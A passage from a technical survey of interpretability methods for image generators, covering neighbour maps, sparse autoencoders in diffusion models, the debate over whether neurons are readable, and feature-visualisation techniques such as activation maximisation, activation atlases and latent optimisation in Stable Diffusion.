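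For "capital letter a", the sliders would show which attributes the model varies when the prompt doesn't specify them. They would miss anything that CLIP represents poorly. They also give little indication of how often each attribute appears, because a slider can push the model towards a red letter that it would almost never draw from the prompt alone.

### Maps of neighbours

t-SNE draws a two-dimensional map in which similar activations end up close together. It first converts the distances from each point i into probabilities:

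p(j | i) ∝ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The user chooses a "perplexity", roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point, and the program sets each σᵢ to match it. The program then averages the probabilities for the two directions to get pᵢⱼ. It places points y on the map so that the map's own probabilities, qᵢⱼ ∝ 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), match pᵢⱼ as closely as possible, which it does by minimising Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

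These formulas explain why cluster sizes on the map mean little. If one isolated cluster is ten times as wide as another but otherwise identical, its σᵢ values are also ten times as large. The probabilities are then the same, so the two clusters appear about the same size on the map.

Distances between clusters are unreliable for a different reason. When two points are far apart, pᵢⱼ is almost zero, so their term in the sum is too. Placing two unrelated clusters at the wrong distance therefore barely increases the sum, whereas separating neighbours increases it a lot.

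UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph, then pulls linked points together and pushes others apart. It also rescales distances around each point, so the same cautions apply. Its large-scale layout depends heavily on where the points start.

Several checks can catch a misleading map:

- Draw it again with different perplexities and random starts, and ignore any cluster that doesn't persist.
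- For each point, count how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the full data are still among its ten nearest on the map.
- Make a map of random noise with the same covariance. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, showed that pure noise can form convincing clumps at low perplexity.
- Colour the points by denoising step and layer. If the activations come from several steps, the map may separate the steps and show nothing about the pictures.
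- Test any cluster that matters using the original activations.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example of the last check in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They used UMAP to plot 32,000 directions from DINOv2, the vision network that Bohacek and colleagues used for their audit. Directions useful for separating objects from their background occupied a distinct region of the map. This grouping doesn't depend on the map, because in the full space these directions were also more similar to one another than average and varied in fewer independent ways than a random selection did.

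Neither method gives a direction that an experimenter could add to the activations. A map may show a cluster of green letters, but steering the model towards green requires a direction from PCA, a probe or an SAE.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

PCA cannot find more directions than there are neurons, and its directions must be at right angles. Suppose two neurons encode three attributes, only one of which is present in any patch. The attributes point in the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120° apart. If they are equally common, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot pick out the three attributes. A dictionary of three directions, with one active at a time, describes every patch exactly.

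An SAE learns such a dictionary from the activations h of many patches. The encoder decides which directions are active and how strongly, and the decoder adds them up:

s = TopK(W_enc · (h − b) + a)

ĥ = W_dec · s + b

Here a and b are learned offsets, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², usually with an extra term that revives directions that have stopped activating.

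Instead of using TopK, an older design keeps s from going below zero and adds a penalty λ · Σ s to the loss. This penalty makes every active direction too weak. If a single direction of length one should have strength c, minimising (c − s)² + λs gives s = c − λ/2. TopK avoids this, but it allows as many directions for a blank patch of sky as for a crowded street. BatchTopK is a compromise that fixes only the average number of active directions per input across a batch.

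The user must choose the number of directions and k. Reconstruction quality isn't enough to choose either, because it generally improves as either grows. With more directions, a single direction for dogs may split into several for breeds, which helps only if the question is about breeds. A larger k means more directions to read for every patch.

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such choices by training 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers that generate a picture in one step. The experiments combined five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. Some SAEs reconstructed the activations very well while leaving much of the dictionary almost unused.

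They also made the dictionary searchable with words. For every direction that was active in at least 64 pictures, a model that matches images with text embeds the patches that activate it most. To find a direction for red, the user can search for "red dress", or first subtract the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" so that the search doesn't return a direction for dresses in general.

The subtraction gave larger average changes towards the target, but it didn't consistently preserve the rest of the picture better. At best, a single direction achieved 86% of the change produced by an intervention that used activations from a finished target picture. The researchers chose the best strength separately for each case, so one fixed strength would probably produce less change.

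### Sparse autoencoders in SDXL Turbo

The first large study of this kind on a text-to-image model was *One-Step is Enough*, by Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024). They generated pictures from 1.5 million captions with SDXL Turbo, using one denoising step per picture. They recorded the change that each of four transformer blocks made to its input at 16 × 16 positions, which gave 384 million sets of 1,280 numbers per block. They trained a separate SAE for each block. The best SAEs had 5,120 directions, with 160 active at any position.

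The researchers built a benchmark of 296 pairs of prompts, in nine categories of edit, to see what the directions do. The two prompts in a pair differ in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny", and both runs start from the same noise. The program finds the directions that are more active in the bunny run than in the pig run and transfers them into the pig run. A good set of directions makes the picture match the bunny prompt better while changing as little else as possible.

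For the same amount of change to the picture, the SAE directions matched the new prompt better than individual neurons did in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting an object, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere instead. Transferring the raw activations also worked surprisingly well, and the SAE edits came closer to that method's results as they used more directions. The main advantage of an SAE here is that an experimenter can transfer only part of the difference between the pictures.

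The blocks had partly different roles. Edits of colour, material, background and style relied most on directions from the last of the four blocks, so it would be a sensible place to look for the green of the letter A. Edits that added or changed objects relied mainly on the block before it. An early block strongly affected composition when the researchers edited pictures by hand, but it was seldom selected in the benchmark, perhaps because each pair shares its starting noise and most of its prompt, and so probably much of its composition.

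Guidance complicates such edits in ordinary diffusion models. If an edit changes the estimates with and without the prompt by the same Δ, the guided estimate also changes by Δ, whatever the guidance strength w. Surkov and colleagues therefore add the direction when the model runs with the prompt and subtract it when it runs without. If the two effects are equal and opposite, the guided estimate changes by (2w − 1)Δ, which is 9Δ when w is 5. Steering strengths from studies with different guidance settings are therefore hard to compare.

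### Features that change during denoising

Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each stage of denoising, whereas Surkov and colleagues reused the dictionaries from their one-step runs. Over the 20 steps of the original SDXL, these dictionaries still explained most of the variance they had explained in the one-step runs, and the set of active directions soon settled, changing little from step to step. The dictionaries are therefore usable throughout the run, but a direction that helps to reconstruct the activations at every step can still affect the picture differently early and late.

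Two dictionaries from 2026 explicitly account for the step. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), as described in *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026), rescales and shifts the activations by an amount that depends on the step before they enter a single SAE. This adjusts for changes in the typical size of the activations, but each step is still read separately.

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) gives each direction a time course. Most of what a layer computes at one step is predictable from the step before, so an SAE trained on the activations from all steps joined into one list would use its capacity on content that persists from step to step.

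Their solution is to subtract the part of each activation that can be predicted from the previous one. Suppose the fitted rule predicts that each activation will be nine tenths of the one before, and the first three activations are 10, 14 and 12.6. The rule predicts 9 at the second step, which leaves a residual of 5, and 12.6 at the third, which leaves a residual of 0. The jump at the second step is visible in both later activations but only in the second step's residual.

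The researchers tested this on one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, sampling six points from each 50-step run. With 3,840 directions, their SAE explained 31% of the variance of the residuals, compared with 18% for an SAE trained on the raw activations. On the raw activations, their SAE explained less than the other one (47% compared with 58%), as expected from the method. About 59% of their SAE's directions had at least three fifths of their change, measured by squared size, in a single interval, compared with 37% for the other SAE. When the researchers changed the prompt partway through a run, they could also tell when the switch had happened from the directions that changed most.

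The method therefore complements the prompt-switching experiments of Sammani and colleagues, which show when an attribute can still change but not what changes inside the network. The method's timing is coarse, though, because it samples points ten steps apart.

Neither approach links one part of the network to another. Lei and Yao trained a single dictionary of 10,240 directions for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL 1.0, keeping 20 directions active at each position. A small adapter for each block converts its activations to a common form, and a correction adjusts the encoder for the step and block. Without the adapters, many directions became redundant, and the effective number of independent directions fell from 433 to 187.

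A single dictionary lets a researcher follow a concept from block to block. For most of the concepts tested, an early block contributed most at the start of denoising, but its share then fell as the shares of the middle and last blocks rose. For a horse, a bench, a train and an aeroplane, some directions were active in the first block early in denoising and then faded, while different ones became active in the last block later. The set of directions representing a concept therefore changes between blocks, and no single direction represents the horse throughout.

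There are two reasons for caution. The shares add up to one, so a fall in the early block's share forces a rise elsewhere even if no other block becomes more active. Training includes a term that pushes the blocks' average readings to be alike, so the directions they share aren't independent evidence that the network represents concepts in a common way.

The shared dictionary left 40.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49.2% for four separate SAEs that had nearly four times as many parameters in total. But the shared dictionary ran on 50-step generation and the separate SAEs on one-step generation, so the two figures come from different activations. A fairer comparison would use separate SAEs trained on the same 50-step runs.

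### Different dictionaries from the same data

Lei and Yao also measured how much the directions chosen for a concept depend on the random noise from which the pictures are generated. When they changed the starting noise, the ten directions most associated with an object overlapped with the previous ten by 0.525 (the number in both sets divided by the number in either), or about seven out of ten. The one-step SAEs scored 0.737, or between eight and nine. Averaging over several random starts, as Lei and Yao did, reduces this dependence.

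A more basic problem is that retraining the SAE can produce a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that a large SAE trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of its directions between random starts. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few directions, and many dictionaries do this about equally well. For example, if long ears and a short tail always appear together, one dictionary may represent both with a single direction, while another may use a separate direction for each.

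The archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. This keeps directions that point away from all the data out of the dictionary. Fel and colleagues call it a stable variant and used it for their 32,000 directions in DINOv2, although that model only analyses pictures and doesn't generate them.

Two laboratories can find the same feature only if their method is stable, but stability doesn't show that the network uses that feature. A method that always returned the average activation would be perfectly stable. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that an SAE can give plausible results even on an untrained network.

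A single direction may also not stand for a single concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering direction that made a language model perform a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, adding together two directions that each produced one task made the model perform an unrelated task. Hewitt optimised these directions to behave this way, so the results don't show how often this happens with directions from an SAE. But they are a good reason to test a direction at several strengths before naming it.

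### Music and biological sequences

These methods need only activations, so they also work on generators of other kinds of data. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained SAEs on a music generator and found familiar musical concepts as well as consistent patterns with no established name. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) studied ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, and found up to 2,548 directions per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, compared with at most 46 single neurons. However, the dictionaries had many more directions than the layers had neurons, which gave them more chances to match. Protein databases make such matches easier to check than impressions of a picture's style.

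### Neurons or a learned dictionary

An SAE is a second network with its own errors, and it would be unnecessary if the original neurons were readable. Researchers usually think they aren't. Anthropic (2023) called neurons an unnatural unit for human understanding and cited a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still treats such polysemantic neurons as an established phenomenon.

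Most of the recent argument concerns the hidden units of a transformer's MLP layers, which process each position separately. These units are different from the 1,280 numbers that a block passes on, which Kim and colleagues judged unsuitable for direct reading. Each hidden unit adds a fixed direction, multiplied by its activation, to the layer's output, so the output is already a sum of directions, like an SAE's reconstruction. The question is whether a few of these directions account for most of the output and whether each has a recognisable meaning.

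In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly do. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped discover the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and reports on two models.

The first is InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, on the same data and at the same size, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, but these did not combine unrelated things. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

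The second is Qwen3-32B, a language model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations count separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Counting the signs separately makes the one-job standard easier to meet, because a neuron that responds to dogs when positive and to tax law when negative meets it for each sign. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate also depends on how many weak activations are included.

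Whether a unit has one meaning or several depends partly on how broadly we choose to define concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a unit responding to cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. The same is true of directions in SAEs. One direction in Lei and Yao's dictionary responds to the bodies of horses, cats and dogs. They interpret it as representing four-legged animals, but someone who counted each species as a separate concept might call it polysemantic.

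A related post on Anthropic's research blog in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, references to the password cracker John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel.

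The finding is narrower than a claim that 99% of neurons respond to one thing, since the John neuron clearly doesn't. When that neuron is active, someone reading the model's prior can tell which word the model has become more likely to produce, but not whether the text is about software or scripture.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed measurements for another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. A second model, given written descriptions of neurons, predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons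 are genuinely polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the switching-off test on 23 open language models. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, nobody could read that many per token.

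Neurons compare better with SAEs than those totals suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations built from MLP neurons need no more units than those built from SAE directions. A single behaviour depends on a manageable number of neurons, even though reproducing everything a model predicts may take a great many.

Neurons do fairly well on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that selected neurons steered language models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

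Other researchers are sceptical of the broader claims. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. That figure doesn't contradict the 90%, because researchers can know what each neuron responds to and still understand little about how the neurons work together.

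For image generators, the limited evidence points the other way. In one benchmark, 51,200 MLP neurons in each block of SDXL Turbo did worse than SAEs in most categories. But the benchmark measures editing, and a neuron with a clear meaning could still be poor for editing if the model spreads the same attribute over many other neurons. Surkov and colleagues, who trained the SAEs and ran the benchmark, also had to rescale the neurons before ranking them, so a different ranking might narrow the gap.

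Cammarata's results for images come from a classifier, which doesn't generate images. They suggest that readability depends on details of the architecture, so it could differ between a U-Net and a diffusion transformer. To compare the options for the letter A, a researcher could use half of the generated letters to pick the MLP neuron, the SAE direction and the principal component that best separate green letters from the rest. The researcher could then test which of the three still predicts the colour in the other half, and steer with each to see which one changes it.

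## Making an image that shows what a feature responds to

A direction that predicts which letters come out green may respond to something other than the colour, such as a plain background that often accompanies green letters. To find out, researchers commonly search a dataset for the pictures that activate the feature most, steer the model with the feature and look at the result, or adjust a picture step by step until the feature becomes very active. The last method, activation maximisation, is feature visualisation in the narrow sense.

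### Dataset examples, steering and optimisation

Dataset examples are real pictures, and a researcher can also look at those that activate the feature only moderately. But things in real pictures tend to occur together. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that if a unit is active for a photograph of a bird on a branch, it could be responding to the bird or to the branch. Researchers also often look at only the nine pictures that activate a unit most, and these may all show the same thing even if the unit responds to several.

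Steering shows how a feature affects later layers, which can differ from what activates the feature. For instance, a feature might respond to the outline of a letter and cause later layers to fill the letter with green. The effect may matter more than the activating input in a study of defaults, but explaining why the green appears requires knowing both.

Optimisation can separate things that occur together, because the program changes only what affects the activation. Nguyen and colleagues optimised pictures until a captioning network produced the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got pictures of branches and trees without any birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph and gave it to the network, its caption still included a bird. The network had evidently learned to associate branches with birds. Someone searching through photographs could easily miss this, since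 most of the pictures with that caption would contain both.

### Following the gradient

Let a(x) be the activation of the feature when the network receives picture x. The program looks for

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

where R(x) is a penalty for implausible pictures. Starting from random noise or some other picture, it repeatedly computes the gradients and takes a small step:

x ← x + ε₁ · ∇a(x) − ε₂ · ∇R(x)

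This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.

Without the penalty, the result is usually fine-grained noise that activates the feature strongly but that people can't recognise as anything. One reason is that an image has many pixels, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in activation. Suppose the activation were a weighted sum of 50,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.02 in the right direction would raise the activation by 10, but few people would notice the difference in the image. Real networks aren't linear, but tiny changes can add up in them too.

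The architecture also contributes to the noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, write that they don't fully understand the noise, but that much of it seems to come from layers that shrink the image. A filter that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixel 3 affects two outputs and pixel 4 only one. In two dimensions, some pixels affect four outputs and others one, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern. Each such layer adds another pattern as the gradient passes back to the image.

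The standard remedies are:

- **Smoothing.** The program penalises total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the picture after each step. This also weakens real edges.
- **Small random changes.** The program shifts, rotates and rescales the picture slightly before each step. A pattern that depends on the exact position of each pixel then stops working.
- **Rescaling the gradient.** The program weakens the fine-grained part of the gradient, so broad shapes form first. This doesn't change where the maxima are, but it can change which one the program reaches.
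- **A learned prior.** The program searches only among pictures that a generative model can produce, or uses such a model to judge how plausible a picture is.

Maximising a unit's activation dates from 2009 for artificial networks. Neuroscientists had used real pictures in a similar way since the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel found cells in a cat's brain that respond to bars at particular angles. Among the remedies, total variation penalties and random shifts date from 2015, and generative models from 2016. For most of their pictures, Olah and colleagues combined random changes with a rescaled gradient and ran 2,560 steps. They place the remedies on a scale from weak to strong. Without any remedy the pictures are noise, while a very strong prior makes the search almost a search through the dataset, with the same difficulty in separating what a feature responds to from what often appears alongside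 it.

### Several pictures for one feature

A single optimised picture shows one input that activates a feature strongly, but not which changes to that input leave the activation the same. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) explain this with two kinds of cell in the visual cortex that both respond to stripes at a particular angle. A simple cell responds only when the dark and light bands are in particular places, while a complex cell responds wherever they fall. Maximising the activation gives one striped patch for either cell, so the picture doesn't show which kind of cell it came from.

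In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, they therefore optimise a batch of pictures together:

Σ a(xᵢ) + α · Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second term rewards natural-looking pictures, and the third rewards the distance between the two most similar pictures in the batch. Rewarding the average distance would be a mistake, because the program could then put half the pictures at one extreme and half at the other.

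Random starts alone don't give the same variety. In their model of a complex cell, four of six ordinary runs ended at the same picture. With the distance term, the pictures covered all positions of the stripes evenly. In one layer of the image classifier VGG-19, they could at least double the smallest distance for every unit while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum. For some units, the distance grew a hundredfold. Units in a network with random weights tolerated much less variation, so training must have produced most of this tolerance.

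Olah and colleagues used a similar term and revised one of their interpretations as a result. A single picture had suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Several of the more varied pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur. The dataset examples supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture. The term can also add variety unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

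If a feature is thought to respond to green, a batch of images containing green letters, leaves and cars would support that interpretation. If every image in the batch contained a letter, the feature would probably respond to something more specific, such as green letters.

### Maps of a whole layer

Making a picture for every neuron still doesn't show which combinations of neurons the network uses. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) addresses this by combining feature visualisation with the neighbour maps from UMAP. The procedure has four steps:

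1. Run a million training pictures through InceptionV1 and save one layer's activations at one random position in each.
2. Use UMAP to arrange the activations in two dimensions.
3. Divide the map into a grid and average the activations in each cell.
4. Optimise a picture for each average.

The resulting atlas is a large sheet of small pictures, with animal heads in one region and text or fruit in others. A middle layer's atlas has separate regions for sand and water, both of which contribute to the label "sandbar", while the last layer's atlas combines them in a single picture. Comparing layers by their atlases gives a result that is easier to interpret than a CKA score, but less exact.

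The people in the middle layer's atlas all have much the same skin colour, which the article suggests may reflect the training data. Audits look for this kind of skew, and the atlas shows it without anyone having to ask about skin colour first. But averaging could exaggerate the skew. If most of the activations in a cell come from pictures of light-skinned people, the average will resemble them, and the minority will not appear in the atlas. Counting the original pictures behind each cell would show how uneven the data is.

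The atlas also depends on which pictures supply the activations and where UMAP places those activations. Two unlike activations may fall into the same cell, and their average may then not correspond to anything the network normally computes.

### Matching real activations instead of maximising

Even with the standard remedies, pictures made from newer networks are often full of repeated fragments, such as a dozen dog noses, because the objective increases with each additional position that responds strongly. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) addresses this by adjusting a picture until its activations have the same distribution as those of real reference pictures, instead of maximising the response.

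The program sorts each channel's activations and compares them in order with the average sorted values for the reference pictures. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are 5, 0 and 4, and the reference averages are 0, 1 and 6. Matching them from lowest to highest gives the three positions targets of 6, 0 and 1. The largest error is at the third position, where the channel should respond much less. This removes the second nose, because the real pictures contain only one, without specifying where the first should be.

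To visualise a class of object, VITAL uses random pictures of that class as references. For a neuron inside the network, it uses the patches that activate the neuron most. These patches also contain irrelevant things, such as the grass behind an animal, so VITAL weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the neuron.

CLIP recognised the intended class in 66.6% of VITAL's pictures for the classifier ResNet50, compared with 29.9% for the best competing method and 69.1% for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL also did better when participants had to describe a picture without knowing its class. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make a picture for a class and two to three minutes to make one for an inner neuron.

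However, VITAL depends more closely on the dataset, so it can't easily show a response that the reference pictures lack, such as the captioner's birdless branch. One part of the user study is also biased towards VITAL. Participants judged how well the pictures for inner neurons matched the patches that activate those neurons most. VITAL builds its pictures to match patches of this kind, while MACO, the method it was compared with, maximises the activation. The free descriptions are therefore better evidence than these judgements.

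### Latent visualisation by optimisation

All of these methods were developed for networks that analyse pictures. Diffusion models complicate them because the input is a noisy latent and the same feature may do different things at different steps. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) adapted the method to a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles. They studied one attention layer in the expanding part of the U-Net, using an SAE from an earlier project. For comparison, they also optimised the layer's raw channels.

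The procedure, latent visualisation by optimisation, goes like this:

1. **Choose the timesteps.** Run the model on its training set and record the 20 most active features at each timestep. A feature's activity is how often it makes this list. Select up to three peaks of activity, at least 100 timesteps apart, and make a separate picture for each.
2. **Make a starting picture.** Generate a picture while steering with the feature, at the timesteps where it is normally active. The size of the push is a chosen strength times the feature's largest recorded activation at that step. Encode the result as a latent z.
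3. **Add matching noise.** The network expects a certain amount of noise at timestep t, so compute z_noisy = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, with fresh random noise ε each time. This is the noising formula from training, with α_t = √ᾱ_t and σ_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t).
4. **Improve the latent.** Run the network on z_noisy at timestep t, read the feature's activation and change z to increase it, subject to the penalties. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a hundred times.
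5. **Decode.** Turn the final z into a picture.

Optimising the latent rather than the pixels is about ten times faster, because the program doesn't have to compute gradients through the image decoder. It also avoids the checkerboard patterns that the decoder would add. But the program can produce latents unlike any the decoder was trained on, which decode to overexposed pictures.

Two penalties discourage this. Latent values normally lie between −3 and 3, so the range penalty is the average of max(|z| − 3, 0)² over the latent. Before averaging, a value of 4 contributes 1, a value of 5 contributes 4, and a value of 2 contributes 0. The moment penalty is |mean(z)| + |sd(z) − 1|, which keeps the latent's mean and standard deviation close to their usual values of 0 and 1. A latent with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 has a moment penalty of 0.7.

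The final settings were as follows:

| Setting | Raw channels | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Steering strength for the starting picture | 50 | 500 |
| Timesteps steered | Those where the feature is active | Those where the feature is active |
| Matching noise | On or off, whichever looks better | On or off, whichever looks better |
| Weakening of fine detail in the gradient | On | On |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
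| Optimisation steps | 100 | 100 |
| Random shift, rotation and scaling | 1, 5° and 1.1 | 1, 5° and 1.1 |
| Weight of the moment penalty | None | 0.5 |
| Weight of the range penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of the total variation penalty | 0.5 | None |
| Blurring of the gradient | 0.5 | None |

Each feature takes about a minute on one A100 graphics card, so ten thousand features would take about a week. Recording the activations in step 1 takes more computing power than the optimisation.

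### What the pictures showed

The images made from the raw channels were confusing. Those for channel 25 mixed fur, eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Those for channel 1214 showed butterfly-like shapes at the last timestep and mostly noise at the other two peaks.

Visualising SAE feature 9984 produced coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, at every peak and from different random starts. The dataset examples had no object or texture in common, but their compositions followed the same diagonal. Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that the feature responds to diagonal composition, and that the examples alone would not have made this clear. The result is attractive because people auditing a model's defaults would probably not think to check for diagonals.

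The images for feature 10331 showed human figures at two of its three peaks. Its highest activation, 6.7, came at t = 621, where the feature was least often among the 20 most active. At t = 121 the activation reached only 1.8, and the images were plain and looked like the starting image. How often a feature is active is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it can respond.

These results suggest that SAE features are easier to visualise than raw channels in this layer, but it is difficult to say how much easier. The study covers one layer of one old model and has no quantitative measure of clarity, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose the settings by visual judgement. They write that many SAE features gave clear pictures, but "many" could mean a tenth of them or most of them.

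The two kinds of feature also had different settings, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference. Tuning each method separately is reasonable, since the best settings for one could work poorly for the other, but it means the comparison is between two complete procedures.

The activation levels don't separate the good pictures from the bad ones either. Channel 25 reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, and channel 1214 reached 11.7, against 2.5 to 3.5. Szokalski and Modrzejewski interpret these as adversarial maxima, inputs that exploit the network without showing what the channel is for. But the diagonal feature also overshot, reaching 10.6 against a normal range of 3 to 4. The three values are 2.9, 3.3 and 2.7 times the top of their normal ranges, so if overshooting counts against the fur, it should count against the diagonals too. Only the pictures' appearance and their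 agreement with dataset examples separate them.

Channel 25 also looks more coherent if "animals" counts as a concept. All of its dataset examples were animals, and its optimised pictures were made of animal parts.

### The importance of the starting picture

Without the steered starting picture, every channel and SAE feature tested produced noise. Some of the noise returned in longer runs, with fine-grained artefacts visible after 1,000 or 2,000 steps at the usual learning rate. The method therefore works partly because it stops early, while the picture still resembles its starting point.

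This makes it important to know how much of the final picture was already in the starting picture. For the diagonal feature, the steered pictures were grey-beige and had no consistent diagonal, so the optimisation must have added it. But two of the six SAE features used to tune most of the settings also gave diagonals, one as green strokes and the other as cables. The layer may have many diagonal features, or the procedure may tend to produce diagonals. Swapping the steered starting pictures of feature 9984 and an unrelated feature would help to decide between these explanations.

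With weak penalties, the image for SAE feature 14 looked something like a muddy crowd. Stronger random changes, or either of the latent penalties, turned it into cables. Szokalski and Modrzejewski prefer the cables because they match the dataset examples, and suggest that the stronger settings helped the optimisation escape a poor maximum. They may be right, but if agreement with dataset examples helps decide which settings are best, it can't also be independent evidence that the images are correct.

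Adding the matching noise mattered surprisingly little. The network should process a clean latent incorrectly at a timestep where its input is normally noisy, but adding noise improved the images for only two of the six raw channels tested. It made two worse, and neither version was clearly better for the other two. For the SAE features, the noise usually made almost no difference. Because the researchers kept whichever version looked better for each feature, not all the final images show the network working under normal conditions.

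These results may also understate what steering can do. A strength of 500, taken literally, is 500 times the feature's largest recorded activation, although weaker steering had no visible effect on most SAE features. Surkov and colleagues made recognisable edits with SAE directions in SDXL Turbo, so the grey pictures here may be due more to this layer or this way of steering than to a limit of steering in general.

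For early layers, a much simpler version of the method worked without an SAE and gave clear geometric and colour patterns, much like those in image classifiers. The gradient passes through fewer layers there and picks up less noise. A researcher trying the method on another diffusion model could start with those layers, where mistakes are easier to notice.

### Separating the feature from the generator's prior

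Any method that keeps the pictures plausible must have some standard of plausibility. Nguyen and colleagues make this explicit by treating the optimisation as sampling from a distribution. If y means "the unit is active", Bayes' rule gives

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(y | x) + ∇ log p(x)

The first term on the right comes from the network under study, and the second is the score of a prior over images. The penalty R(x) plays the role of −log p(x). Leaving it out is equivalent to assuming that all images are equally likely, and penalising large pixel values is equivalent to assuming a Gaussian prior. If a generative model supplies the prior, the resulting image reflects that model's defaults as well as the feature.

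*FeatInv*, by Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), trains an add-on that lets MiniSD, a small version of Stable Diffusion, turn a classifier's activations back into pictures. It doesn't optimise anything for a single feature. MiniSD's own weights stay fixed, and its prompt is always "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image". A good reconstruction should produce activations similar to the original ones when it is fed back through the classifier.

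Neukirch and colleagues tried this with the activations at every position and with their average over all positions, which contains much less information:

| Input to the generator | Similarity to the original activations (cosine) | Same top label as the original | Distance from real pictures (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at every position | 0.40 to 0.61 | 63% to 81% | 7 to 12 |
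| Average over positions | 0.09 to 0.18 | 18% to 23% | 26 to 36 |

The ranges cover three classifiers. MiniSD scored about 29 on the last measure when it generated pictures from the class names alone. The pictures made from averages were therefore about as realistic as MiniSD's ordinary output, although they matched the original activations poorly. Their realism came from the generator, so it is almost no evidence of how well they represent the classifier.

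This is as Bayes' rule would suggest, since the result depends more on the prior when the activations specify less. The best guidance settings fit the same explanation. Pictures made from averages needed a guidance of 8 to look natural, while those made from full activations did best at 1.75. Reconstructions of paintings, which differ in style from the photographs used to train the add-on, kept much of the content but drifted further in style.

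Images made with a generator can still show what the network learned. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures with their colour channels in the wrong order, then used a generator to visualise its units. The resulting images had the wrong colours too, so the generator had not corrected them. A strong, consistent preference in the network can evidently override the generator's prior, but a weak one may not.

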